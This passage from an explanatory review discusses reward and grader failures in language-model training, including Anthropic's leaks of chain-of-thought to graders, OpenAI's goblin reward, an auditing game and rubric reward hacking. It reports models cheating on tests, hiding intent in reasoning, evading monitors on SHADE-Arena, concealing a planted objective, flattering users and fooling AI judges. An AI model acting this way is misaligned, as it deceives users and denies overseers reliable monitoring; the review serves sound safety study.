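They concluded that pairs in the wrong order are common and lower a trained model's performance. The filter also catches ordinary mistakes and near-ties, so the result doesn't show how much harm any one kind of error does. Training on the whole dataset without filtering brought a modest gain. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 50.09 on 14 benchmarks before preference training and 51.39 after DPO on UltraFeedback.

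Strict filtering can discard useful pairs, as Djuhera and colleagues found when they combined the best pairs from all five datasets. Their first mixture kept only well-written prompts and pairs that the reward model confirmed. With the Llama model, it scored 54.16, barely above the 53.96 of the best existing dataset, and did worse at following instructions. They then added back about 20,000 pairs, including 3,000 with prompts of only average quality, and the score rose to 56.04. The final mixture beat the best existing dataset despite being 30% smaller, so careful selection helped, but checking pairs against the reward model was not enough to identify the useful data. The gain also can't be credited to filtering alone, because the pairs came from five datasets.

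These benchmarks mainly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so a change in values would hardly affect the scores. A filter based on a general reward model would probably remove the false 10s, because an irrelevant reply is easy to recognise. It would also remove pairs in which GPT-4 scored a cautious response higher and the reward model scored a more forthcoming one higher. Because the filter treats both as errors, the remaining data would reflect the reward model's values more closely than the original data did.

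*MAPES* (2026) instead assigns each UltraFeedback pair to the criterion on which the chosen response has the largest lead, and trains on the four resulting groups separately. When criteria tie for the largest lead, which must happen often with ratings from 1 to 5, the pair goes to whichever tied criterion comes first in a fixed order that starts with helpfulness.

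## Anthropic's graders that saw hidden reasoning

Anthropic has disclosed several cases in the training of its Claude models in which software mistakenly gave graders the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A grader that sees this text may follow its instructions exactly and still reward the wrong thing. The software error in these cases came before grading, whereas in UltraFeedback it came after, corrupting scores even though GPT-4's verdicts were sound.

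A grader is anything that turns a model's work into a reward, such as a program that runs tests, a reward model or an AI judge. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) makes many attempts, called episodes, at tasks, and the grader scores them. Each set of tasks and its scoring code form an environment. Current models usually write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer. A developer who wants to reward only the answer has to remove this reasoning before the grader receives the text.

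### Why developers keep reasoning out of the reward

Developers read a model's reasoning to find out what it is trying to do. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers used a second model to read the reasoning and caught the first model subverting coding tests and deceiving users. When they penalised thoughts that revealed misbehaviour, most of the misbehaviour continued, and the first model learned to hide its intent.

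Suppose a policy has to write a program that passes some tests. In one attempt, it notes in its reasoning that the tests cover only three inputs and decides to store those three answers. In another, it writes the same program without mentioning the shortcut. A grader that receives only the program gives both attempts the same score, but an AI judge that also receives the reasoning may mark the first one down for cheating. If the deduction is 0.5 and the two attempts were equally likely to begin with, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ produces the second about 150 times as often as the first, so it still cheats but rarely mentions it in its reasoning.

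### From Opus 4 to Mythos Preview

The first disclosure, in a pilot report on sabotage risk, concerned Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) wrote that its training had put some pressure on Opus 4 and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, that probably discouraged them from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. Anthropic had no strict policy against this at the time. It said it had moved away from the practice with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so that it could rely somewhat more on their reasoning as evidence. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Opus 4.5, its public account of the model's testing, clarifying that it was still not training on the chain of thought.

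The next case was a technical error in the training of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic disclosed in that model's system card. The safety organisation Redwood Research discusses it in a blog post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought). The error exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.

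In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed a much larger error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers. The reward code had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes came from operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases, the reasoning also reached preference models, Anthropic's term for reward models.

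The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 therefore had two separate leaks, and Anthropic's system card described only the smaller one. Before training, Anthropic checks environments for reward hacks and for mismatches between the prompt and the reward. It had found and fixed numerous problems this way, but the checks did not stop this leak. Anthropic judged that its errors posed no significant safety risk with a model of this capability, but said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

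### The August figures

Anthropic's next risk report is dated 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the report's new estimates of the share of training episodes with leaked reasoning, which range from 0.2% for Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview. The newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were at 2.7%, so leaks had either continued after the April disclosure or gone unnoticed in training already under way. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had found more leaks after believing almost all of them were gone.

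These figures are lower bounds, yet some are below Anthropic's earlier ones. The figure for Mythos Preview fell from about 8% to 5.1%. For Opus 4.7, the August estimate is 1.4%, while a comment on the forum copy of Redwood's post quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 7.8%. The August count includes only episodes that Anthropic trained on, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, Anthropic probably lacks a simple record of what each grader received, since its estimates for its own training runs have changed.

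### Whether the leaks changed the models

The 8% figure is the share of episodes in which leaked reasoning could have affected the reward. The share in which it did is probably smaller, because some graders would give the same score without seeing the reasoning. One commenter on Redwood's post argued that this applies to graders for office or computer tasks, which check whether the model finished the job. It does apply to a program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total. Another commenter replied that AI graders often have broader instructions, and might penalise a stated plan to cheat even when their main job is to check the result. Anthropic's statement that preference models received some of the reasoning supports this reply.

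A chain of thought that argues for a wrong answer could also persuade a grader to score it too highly. In testing, Anthropic's training monitors did not reliably catch some realistic reward hacks, including a similar one in which a wrong answer was stated so confidently that an AI grader accepted it.

In April, Anthropic said it did not know whether the leak had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the leak had somewhat affected the model's ability to keep secrets. Its main evidence came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one without alerting a monitor. When the models reasoned at length, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. On a second, unpublished test of the same kind, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude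 Opus, depending on the setting.

According to thezvi, Anthropic believed by August that the leaks had substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning, though it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer, whereas monitoring requires only that a reader can spot an intention to misbehave. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) notes that the model with the most leakage was also noticeably better at concealing illicit behaviour.

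This evidence is only suggestive, because Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, and a more capable model may be better at keeping secrets whether or not its graders saw its reasoning. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are a closer comparison. Opus 4.8 had much less leakage, but in the passage quoted under Redwood's post, Anthropic found no significant difference in how often the two models evaded the monitor on SHADE-Arena. It also found no significant effect on a separate set of monitoring tests. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model on the same episodes and expose the reasoning to the graders of only one copy.

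Even that comparison between Opus models could miss an effect that both inherited. Anthropic starts training new models partly on transcripts from earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood warns that a later model could learn from such transcripts to obscure its reasoning, even if its own graders never saw that reasoning. Removing the reasoning from the graders' input would not undo what the model had already learned by imitation.

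Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that the accidental leaks are not the main problem. He thinks Anthropic's models reveal considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because Anthropic's training puts indirect pressure on the reasoning. The models sometimes do their thinking in the answer, which graders are supposed to score, and they do not distinguish strongly between reasoning and answer. Training that discourages certain statements in answers may therefore discourage them in the reasoning too. This is an informed guess, but if he is right, blocking every leak would only partly protect the reasoning.

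### What 100 grader inputs would have revealed

Redwood's main criticism is that the larger error was easy to find. It argued that reading 100 random samples of the exact text sent to the graders would probably have revealed it, if the reader knew that reasoning should not be there. It estimated that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a fairly reliable process to catch such errors before training would take a couple of person-weeks.

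One can check the claim about 100 samples with a short calculation. If a share $p$ of episodes is affected and someone reads $n$ of them at random, the probability of seeing no affected episode is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.08$ and $n = 100$, the chance that the reader misses the error is $0.92^{100}$, or about 0.02%. According to a news summary on the brokerage site Webull, Anthropic wants new controls to bring leakage below 0.1%. At 0.1%, the reader would miss the error about 90% of the time. The table applies the formula to the published rates and to this target.

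| Share of episodes affected | Source of the figure | Chance that 100 inputs miss it | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview, April estimate | 0.02% | 36 |
| 5.1% | Mythos Preview, August estimate | 0.5% | 58 |
| 2.7% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 6% | 110 |
| 1.4% | Opus 4.7, August estimate | 24% | 213 |
| 0.27% | Opus 4.8 | 76% | about 1,110 |
| 0.2% | Opus 4.6, August estimate | 82% | about 1,500 |
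| 0.1% | Upper limit of Anthropic's target | 90% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | Upper limit for the first Opus 4.6 error | 99% | about 30,000 |

Redwood was right about Mythos Preview on either estimate, but its claim about the earlier models is less certain. Before the August estimates came out, Redwood thought that Anthropic could have found the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 and so perhaps protected Mythos Preview. If only 0.2% of Opus 4.6's episodes had leaked reasoning, a sample of 100 inputs would have missed the error about 80% of the time. But 0.2% is a lower bound, so the true rate may have been higher.

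The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every leak. If the reader notices only half of them, the chance of reading 100 inputs and missing an error that affects 8% of all inputs rises from 0.02% to 1.7%, which is still low. But someone who doesn't know that reasoning should be absent might read all 100 and report nothing. Redwood suspects that poor communication contributed to the problem, and reading more samples would not have fixed the communication.

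A leak of private reasoning into a grader's input is a fault whatever score the grader gives, and one example is enough to confirm it. That makes a leak easier to confirm than a bad preference label. Comparing the grader's scores with human labels would be a less direct check, because it could reveal a leak only where the private reasoning had changed the score.

### Finding rarer leaks

A small random sample is a good routine check for common errors, but it can easily miss rare ones. If none of 100 inputs contains reasoning, the true rate could still be almost 3%, by the same 95% standard. Anthropic would need about 3,000 clean inputs to show that leakage is below 0.1%. A person would need 100 hours to read them at two minutes each.

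Choosing samples deliberately can greatly reduce the work. If a fault in an environment's code exposes the reasoning in every episode, reading one input from each environment will reveal it, however rarely that environment appears in training. Redwood guesses that many teams were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all, which could let such a fault survive. Reading one input per environment could miss a fault that occurs only occasionally, such as when an episode runs unusually long.

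Redwood also suggests checking the most influential parts of training separately. Suppose an error affects 0.01% of episodes, all in the last 1% of the run. The error rate there is 1%, so sampling about 300 inputs from that part gives a 95% chance of finding the error, compared with about 30,000 from the whole run. Before the first full training run, there may be no representative episodes to sample, so checking individual environments matters more then.

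Software can do much of the reading. Redwood proposes taking a random episode, changing only its reasoning and scoring it again. If the score changes, the reasoning has reached the grader. AI judges can score identical text differently, so the developer also has to rescore unchanged episodes to measure normal variation. This test can miss a leak if the grader ignores the reasoning in the sampled episodes. A commenter on the post suggested a more direct automatic test, run before training, to confirm that no reasoning is being used. Such a test could put a unique phrase in the reasoning and search for it in the text sent to the grader.

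Anthropic is making similar changes. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, the company is hiding reasoning from graders by default and adding tripwires that should raise an alarm if any gets through. The new default means that a team that forgets about the problem no longer causes a leak. Redwood praised Anthropic for disclosing the incidents and did not consider them typical of the company's safety work, since Anthropic's case that its current models are safe did not depend much on reading their reasoning.

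## OpenAI's goblin reward and how to find unwanted preferences

A grader can receive the right text and still reward something nobody intended. OpenAI found such a preference after its chat models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward for a playful personality. The case is useful because the fault was so small that a single instance did no harm, and nobody had thought to test for it.

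### From a verbal tic to a reward

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

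According to OpenAI, the goblins didn't show up as a falling test score or a spike in a training metric, as ordinary model bugs do. A creature metaphor doesn't make an answer wrong, so accuracy tests won't detect it. The training reward would have been misleading, because a model that learned the habit would have scored higher. People noticed because they kept seeing the same joke in unrelated conversations.

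With GPT-5.4, employees and users noticed a bigger rise. A second analysis found that creature words were especially common among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, asked for a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the ratio between their mention rates:

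$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.34} \approx 78$$

Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. This doesn't show that a reward was responsible, because the prompt itself encourages whimsy and people who choose a nerdy mentor may ask more questions about fantasy games.

OpenAI then looked at the training runs. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favouring the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

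OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited or how large the uplift was. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creature words. If the datasets were independent and each was equally likely to favour or disfavour creature words, at least 16 of 21 would favour them about 1% of the time. Even a small uplift could have had a large effect. At $\beta = 0.1$, an uplift of 0.2 would multiply the optimal policy's odds of using a creature metaphor by about seven.

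Comparing outputs for the same task removes differences between tasks, such as whether the question is about a fantasy game, but not other differences between the outputs. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and OpenAI wanted this reward to favour playfulness. One could isolate the word's effect by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same response and scoring it again, much as the Microsoft–Yonsei team changed one feature at a time. OpenAI reports no such test. The policy could learn the habit whether the reward favoured the word itself or only the playfulness, because reinforcement learning makes a high-scoring response more likely as a whole, including words that didn't raise the score.

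OpenAI also doesn't say what kind of grader produced the reward. It refers only to a "reward signal", which could mean a reward model trained on human labels, an AI judge prompted about the personality, or a combination. The cause of the preference is therefore unknown. Human annotators may have enjoyed the goblins, or an AI judge may have treated them as a sign of nerdiness. The repair depends on the grader, because a developer can quickly rewrite a judge's prompt, while a reward model with the same fault needs new labels or retraining.

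### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of goblin mentions appeared without it. OpenAI tracked mention rates during training with and without the prompt and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions tripled with the prompt, they nearly tripled without it, from a much lower starting level.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in small open models. They trained models to mention goblins under one of 15 system prompts, then tested each model under the other prompts. They repeated this for three other habits, including sycophancy and reward hacking, for a total of 120 trained models. Before training, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state, with no system prompt. Habits tended to spread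 more widely when the training prompt was closer to the default. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the default and how narrowly the habit spread was 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model. A goblin habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while one learned under some other prompts stayed mostly limited to the training prompt.

Earlier training could make a habit less confined to the prompt it was trained under. Zhao and colleagues measured this confinement as the gap between the mention rate under the training prompt and the average rate under other prompts. When they taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained the same habit under another prompt, the gap fell from 63.5 percentage points to 4.8. Much of that drop is unsurprising, since the first stage had already taught the habit across prompts. But the gap also shrank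 when the two stages taught different habits.

These experiments trained models to imitate text full of goblins, which is a much stronger training signal than a slightly higher reward. They still make OpenAI's explanation plausible, and they point to a danger in re-using a model's outputs as training data. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a reward favours playful responses, some of which mention creatures. The model learns to mention creatures more often, and some of its outputs become demonstrations for later fine-tuning, so the next model starts with a stronger tendency to mention them.

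Suppose one output in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and selecting high-scoring outputs for the next model's training data doubles that share. If each new model reproduces the share in its training data and the selection repeats, three rounds bring the rate to eight in 1,000. Removing the reward would stop the growth, but models trained on the existing examples would still learn to mention goblins at the new rate. The examples may also omit the Nerdy prompt, in which case training on them gives the default assistant the habit directly.

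OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This fits the feedback loop but doesn't prove that re-used outputs caused the increase. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it too.

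OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and banned talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Such an instruction hides the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command that lets users delete the instruction and see the model mention creatures again.

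Zhao and colleagues tested a way to stop a habit learned under one prompt from spreading to others. During training, they penalised changes to the model's behaviour under a reference persona. In a reinforcement-learning experiment, the penalty cut the rate of reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. A developer could use such a penalty without knowing which habit might spread, but it would not remove an unwanted habit from the personality being trained.

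### A reward made of readable criteria

OpenAI could compare outputs with and without "goblin" only because people had already reported the word. Another approach is to build the reward from written criteria, so that a developer can read its preferences before training. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Constitutions to Control*, using Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. That constitution developed from the principles in Constitutional AI.

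They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the constitution into 329 criteria, covering behaviours such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. Many of these rarely arose in the experiments, so the researchers used 89. An AI judge scores each response on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{89} w_i\, s_i(x,y)$$

Here $s_i(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ on criterion $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion. A positive weight rewards the behaviour and a negative one penalises it.

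The weights come from preference labels. A model reads the whole constitution, picks the best of several responses, then picks the best of those left, until it has ranked them all. The researchers assume that the probability of picking $y$ from the remaining set $C$ is

$$P(y \mid x, C) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y' \in C} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

and they choose the weights that make the observed rankings as probable as possible. When only two responses remain, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. They repeated the procedure with three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each one scored the criteria, ranked the responses and then served as the policy.

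The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the labels Gemma made while reading it still favored sycophancy. The reward fitted to those labels gave sycophancy a positive weight, so it raised a response's score. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

As an invented example, suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.5 and sycophancy a weight of 0.2. An honest review of a user's poem scores 3 for accuracy and 0 for sycophancy, for a reward of 1.5. A flattering review scores 2 for accuracy and 3 for sycophancy, for a higher reward of 1.6. Setting the sycophancy weight to zero lowers the flattering review's reward to 1.0, below the honest review's 1.5, without any new labels.

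Sycophancy must be scored carefully because praise may be deserved. Gaebler and colleagues had the judge obtain a fresh response to the same request with the user's opinion removed, then score how far the original verdict had moved towards what the user wanted to hear. They also scored movement in the opposite direction, so that a policy couldn't earn reward simply by contradicting users.

They then penalised both and trained the three models on the responses that the revised reward ranked highest. To measure the effect, they asked each model to rate the same text twice, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. The penalty substantially reduced the gap between the ratings for all three models. It also reduced the gap for written arguments, although training had covered only poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained, partly because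 the judge's sycophancy scores were imprecise.

A fitted weight is an imperfect measure of what a labeller wants. If sycophantic responses also tend to be warmer, and the criteria measure warmth badly, the weight on sycophancy could partly reflect a preference for warmth. The effect on the trained models is stronger evidence than the sign of the weight, because it shows that changing the weight changes the models' behaviour.

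### Biased labels and sign constraints

The second experiment tested whether a readable reward would pick up a bias from its labels. The models had to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers varied only the person's name and pronouns. They then corrupted the labels by flipping those that went against the gender stereotype, with a probability that ranged from 0 to 1.

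GPT-OSS policies trained with conventional reward models picked up the bias. As the flip rate rose, their recommendations became substantially more stereotypical, and this carried over to film recommendations. Policies trained with the weighted criteria changed little. Results for Gemma and Qwen were similar.

The difference arises because none of the criteria records which job goes with which gender, although one measures whether a response treats comparable people differently because of their demographics. The weights therefore cannot directly reward the stereotype, even if the labels favour it. They could still reward it indirectly, through a criterion that happens to correlate with the stereotypical choice.

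The two kinds of reward learned from different data, which makes the result less convincing. The conventional reward models trained on 400 corrupted job comparisons, while the weighted sum used 200 of those and uncorrupted rankings from three other tasks. The uncorrupted rankings probably helped keep its weights steady.

Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version with sign constraints. Desirable behaviours could have only zero or positive weights, and undesirable ones only zero or negative weights. They left two criteria for political arguments unconstrained. The labels still determine how much each constrained criterion matters, but they can no longer reverse its direction, so Gemma's weight on sycophancy can't be positive. This guarantees only that the sycophancy criterion doesn't raise the reward for sycophantic responses. A developer who wants to penalise them still has to set a penalty.

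The models in the gender experiment resisted the bias because of what the criteria left out. The sign constraints made little difference, since the version without them resisted the bias about as well.

### When nobody has named the feature

Leaving a feature out of a reward stops the reward from favouring it only if the other scores don't respond to it. Suppose OpenAI had built the Nerdy reward from readable criteria, which would surely have included playful language with a positive weight. If the AI judge gave creature metaphors high marks for playfulness, the reward would favour goblins even though every name, weight and sign looked correct. The unwanted preference would be inside the score $s_i$, so neither reading the weights nor constraining their signs would reveal it.

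Naming the feature in advance might not have helped either. Gaebler and colleagues chose their 89 criteria mostly by keeping those whose scores varied at least as much as a yes-or-no trait found in 10% of responses. A criterion for creature metaphors would probably have failed that test and been dropped, unless someone had deliberately kept it. The researchers acknowledge that training pressure may shift to behaviours the criteria omit. They also trained on the best responses from fixed sets, so they did not test how well the reward works when a policy can search for new ways to raise its score.

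Several methods try to propose the missing features. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents one called Obj-Disco, which finds the prompts where the actual reward differs most from the reward predicted by known criteria. A language model reads responses to those prompts from successive stages of training and suggests what is changing. Obj-Disco keeps the suggestion that narrows this gap the most, then repeats the process. It captured more than 90% of the behaviour of popular open reward models, and in a safety case study it revealed a growing willingness to discuss illegal acts.

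The remainder could easily include a preference for goblins. If one response in 1,000 contains a creature metaphor, and the metaphor adds 0.5 to a reward with a variance of 1, the habit accounts for about 0.025% of that variance. Obj-Disco is also designed to favour broad trends over isolated cases, which is useful for finding major objectives but not rare ones.

A month before the goblin account, OpenAI researchers published *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which they trained a model to write a rubric that would make an AI judge imitate a given reward model. For a reward model trained on preferences from a general population of users, the rubric rewarded concrete deliverables even when they contained minor inaccuracies, and it favoured accepting the user's premise. Another reward model, for web pages, preferred an attractive page with broken buttons.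 The rubric for general users matched its reward model on only about 76% of comparisons, so it could have missed many smaller preferences. Sodhi and colleagues also caution that editing a rubric may not reliably change the model trained on it.

Automated searches of preference data have similar strengths. *UNMASK* (2026) rediscovered known biases towards length, formatting and apologetic refusals in a benchmark without those biases being specified in advance. *RewardExplainer* (2026) derived six suspect preferences, including those for padding and prestigious-sounding language, from 50 pairs scored by one reward model. As with Anthropic's leaks, a sample of 100 responses would probably miss a word that appeared in one in 1,000.

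Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning may work better for finding a verbal tic than studying the reward. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run both versions on the same ordinary text. At each position, they record the tokens whose logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, rose most after fine-tuning. They then list the tokens recorded most often. A rare word can make the list, because tripling the probability of "goblin" raises its logit by about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3), even if the model would still almost never write it.

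One pass found words related to roughly a third of the biases deliberately planted in models. Kocher and colleagues did not compare successive releases of a commercial chatbot, which would also differ in many legitimate ways. Someone would still have to read the list of words and recognise that "goblin" was out of place.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Researchers can measure how well people find unwanted preferences by planting some in a model and asking people who don't know about them to investigate. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, run at Anthropic with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

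The researchers first trained the model on invented documents claiming that reward models have 52 biases, such as rating recipes more highly if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases. The model also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly. During the same training, they taught it to conceal this objective when questioned.

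Four teams then investigated the model. Three received its weights (the numbers that define the model) and training data. The data included about 70,000 fine-tuning demonstrations, about 10,000 high-scoring examples from reinforcement learning and 4.5 million text sequences, 0.01% of which discussed the invented biases. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send the model messages and read its replies. To succeed, a team had to attribute an odd behaviour to the reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of those biases.

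| Team | Access | Elapsed hours | Total researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and data | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Messages only | More than 14 | More than 70 | No |

The hours for the successful teams count the time until they discovered that the model contained information about the biases. Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. One researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One of these features led to the invented documents.

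Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's replies, making them look like a private note about what not to mention. The model's continuations referred to reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for in the data. The team had already found the documents slightly earlier by searching for an invented name that recurred in them. The recurring name was a flaw in the experiment, and auditors might not have such a clue in a real audit.

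The fourth team found less than 15% of the model's unwanted behaviours and never identified their cause. It came close when it noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but it had too many possible explanations to test. For instance, it couldn't rule out that someone had trained the model on each odd behaviour separately. Seeing the training data would have helped to settle that question.

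The contrast between Teams 3 and 4 is the best evidence that data access mattered. Team 3 had the weights but never used them, so the main difference between the resources the two teams used was the training data. The teams also differed in size and background, and only one team worked under each condition, so how much the data helped is uncertain. Team 4's task was possible in principle, because the model would describe the biases in detail if someone asked about the Oxford study by name.

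Access would not have been enough without a good way to search. At a rate of 0.01%, someone reading at random would again need about 30,000 samples. Marks and colleagues later tried a simple search by meaning, using the same sentence as Team 1, and an invented document was the 20th result. Ordinary search could have replaced the sparse autoencoders for that step, although the autoencoders also worked on some inputs where search failed.

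The game was easier than a real audit in one important way, because its training data included a plain description of the objective. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that OpenAI's training data contained a document about rewarding goblins. The evidence was in thousands of ordinary outputs and their scores. Outsiders could count the creatures in ChatGPT's replies, and some users noticed them, but only someone with access to that evidence could have traced them to the Nerdy reward.

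## Training against a judge with a rubric

OpenAI had to trace the goblins back to the reward that favoured them. Researchers can also start with a known bias by giving it to a judge, training a policy on the judge's scores and observing how the policy changes. The reward is often a rubric score, which is the weighted share of the criteria that the judge marks as met.

### How a small bias grows

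Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is random noise. By their definition, a policy is reward hacking when the average of $B$ rises during training while average quality stays level or falls.

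Suppose a policy's responses begin with an average quality of 60 and an average bias of 3. Their average score is 63, because the noise averages out over many responses. After training, quality has fallen to 58 and bias has risen to 15, so the score is 73. Someone who sees only the scores can't distinguish this from a real ten-point improvement.

A judge's average bias can grow during training even if the judge doesn't change. For example, a judge might add 15 points to any response with a certain feature. If 20% of responses have that feature before training, an audit at that stage would measure an average bias of 3 points. If every response has it after training, the average bias rises to 15 points.

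To separate the terms, Wang and colleagues used two AI judges. One scored each response against the rubric. The other checked only for a chosen feature and added 0.5 when it found it. This bonus was large, because the researchers counted a response as successful if the first judge gave it more than 0.5. They trained a small Qwen model on either general instructions or health questions, using GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The chosen features were certain words, a fixed format, a well-wishing tone and praise for the response's own quality.

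The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were tone in the instruction data and format in the health data, where the researchers suspect that the feature was too rare for the policy to discover. They defined the start of hacking as the first step at which the average bonus and the feature's frequency among top-scoring responses had each passed a threshold. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

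| Data and planted bias | Hacking began at step | Range across thresholds | Early odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health, certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

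The odds ratio shows whether successful responses in the first 60 steps were more likely (above 1) or less likely (below 1) to have the feature. Self-praise was associated with poor answers, so ordinary learning discouraged it and the policy took much longer to find the bonus. A 300-step trial run would not have revealed the problem.

Hacking also damaged the models' other abilities. On IFBench, where software rather than an AI checks whether responses follow instructions, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bonus and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bonus. On Arena-Hard, where an AI evaluator compares responses, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5 and the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that some of the hacked styles also appeal to that evaluator.

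Policies also find such weaknesses in ordinary judges. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that policies began claiming their answers were correct during rubric training, even without a planted bias, and that scores fell when the judge had to ignore those claims and quote supporting text. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that AI judges were easy to exploit even on simple maths problems with clear right or wrong answers.

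### Finding the start from training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that uses training logs to find when hacking began. It sees the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not how much of each score is bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses what the shortcut is, counts how often it occurs and narrows down when it first appeared.

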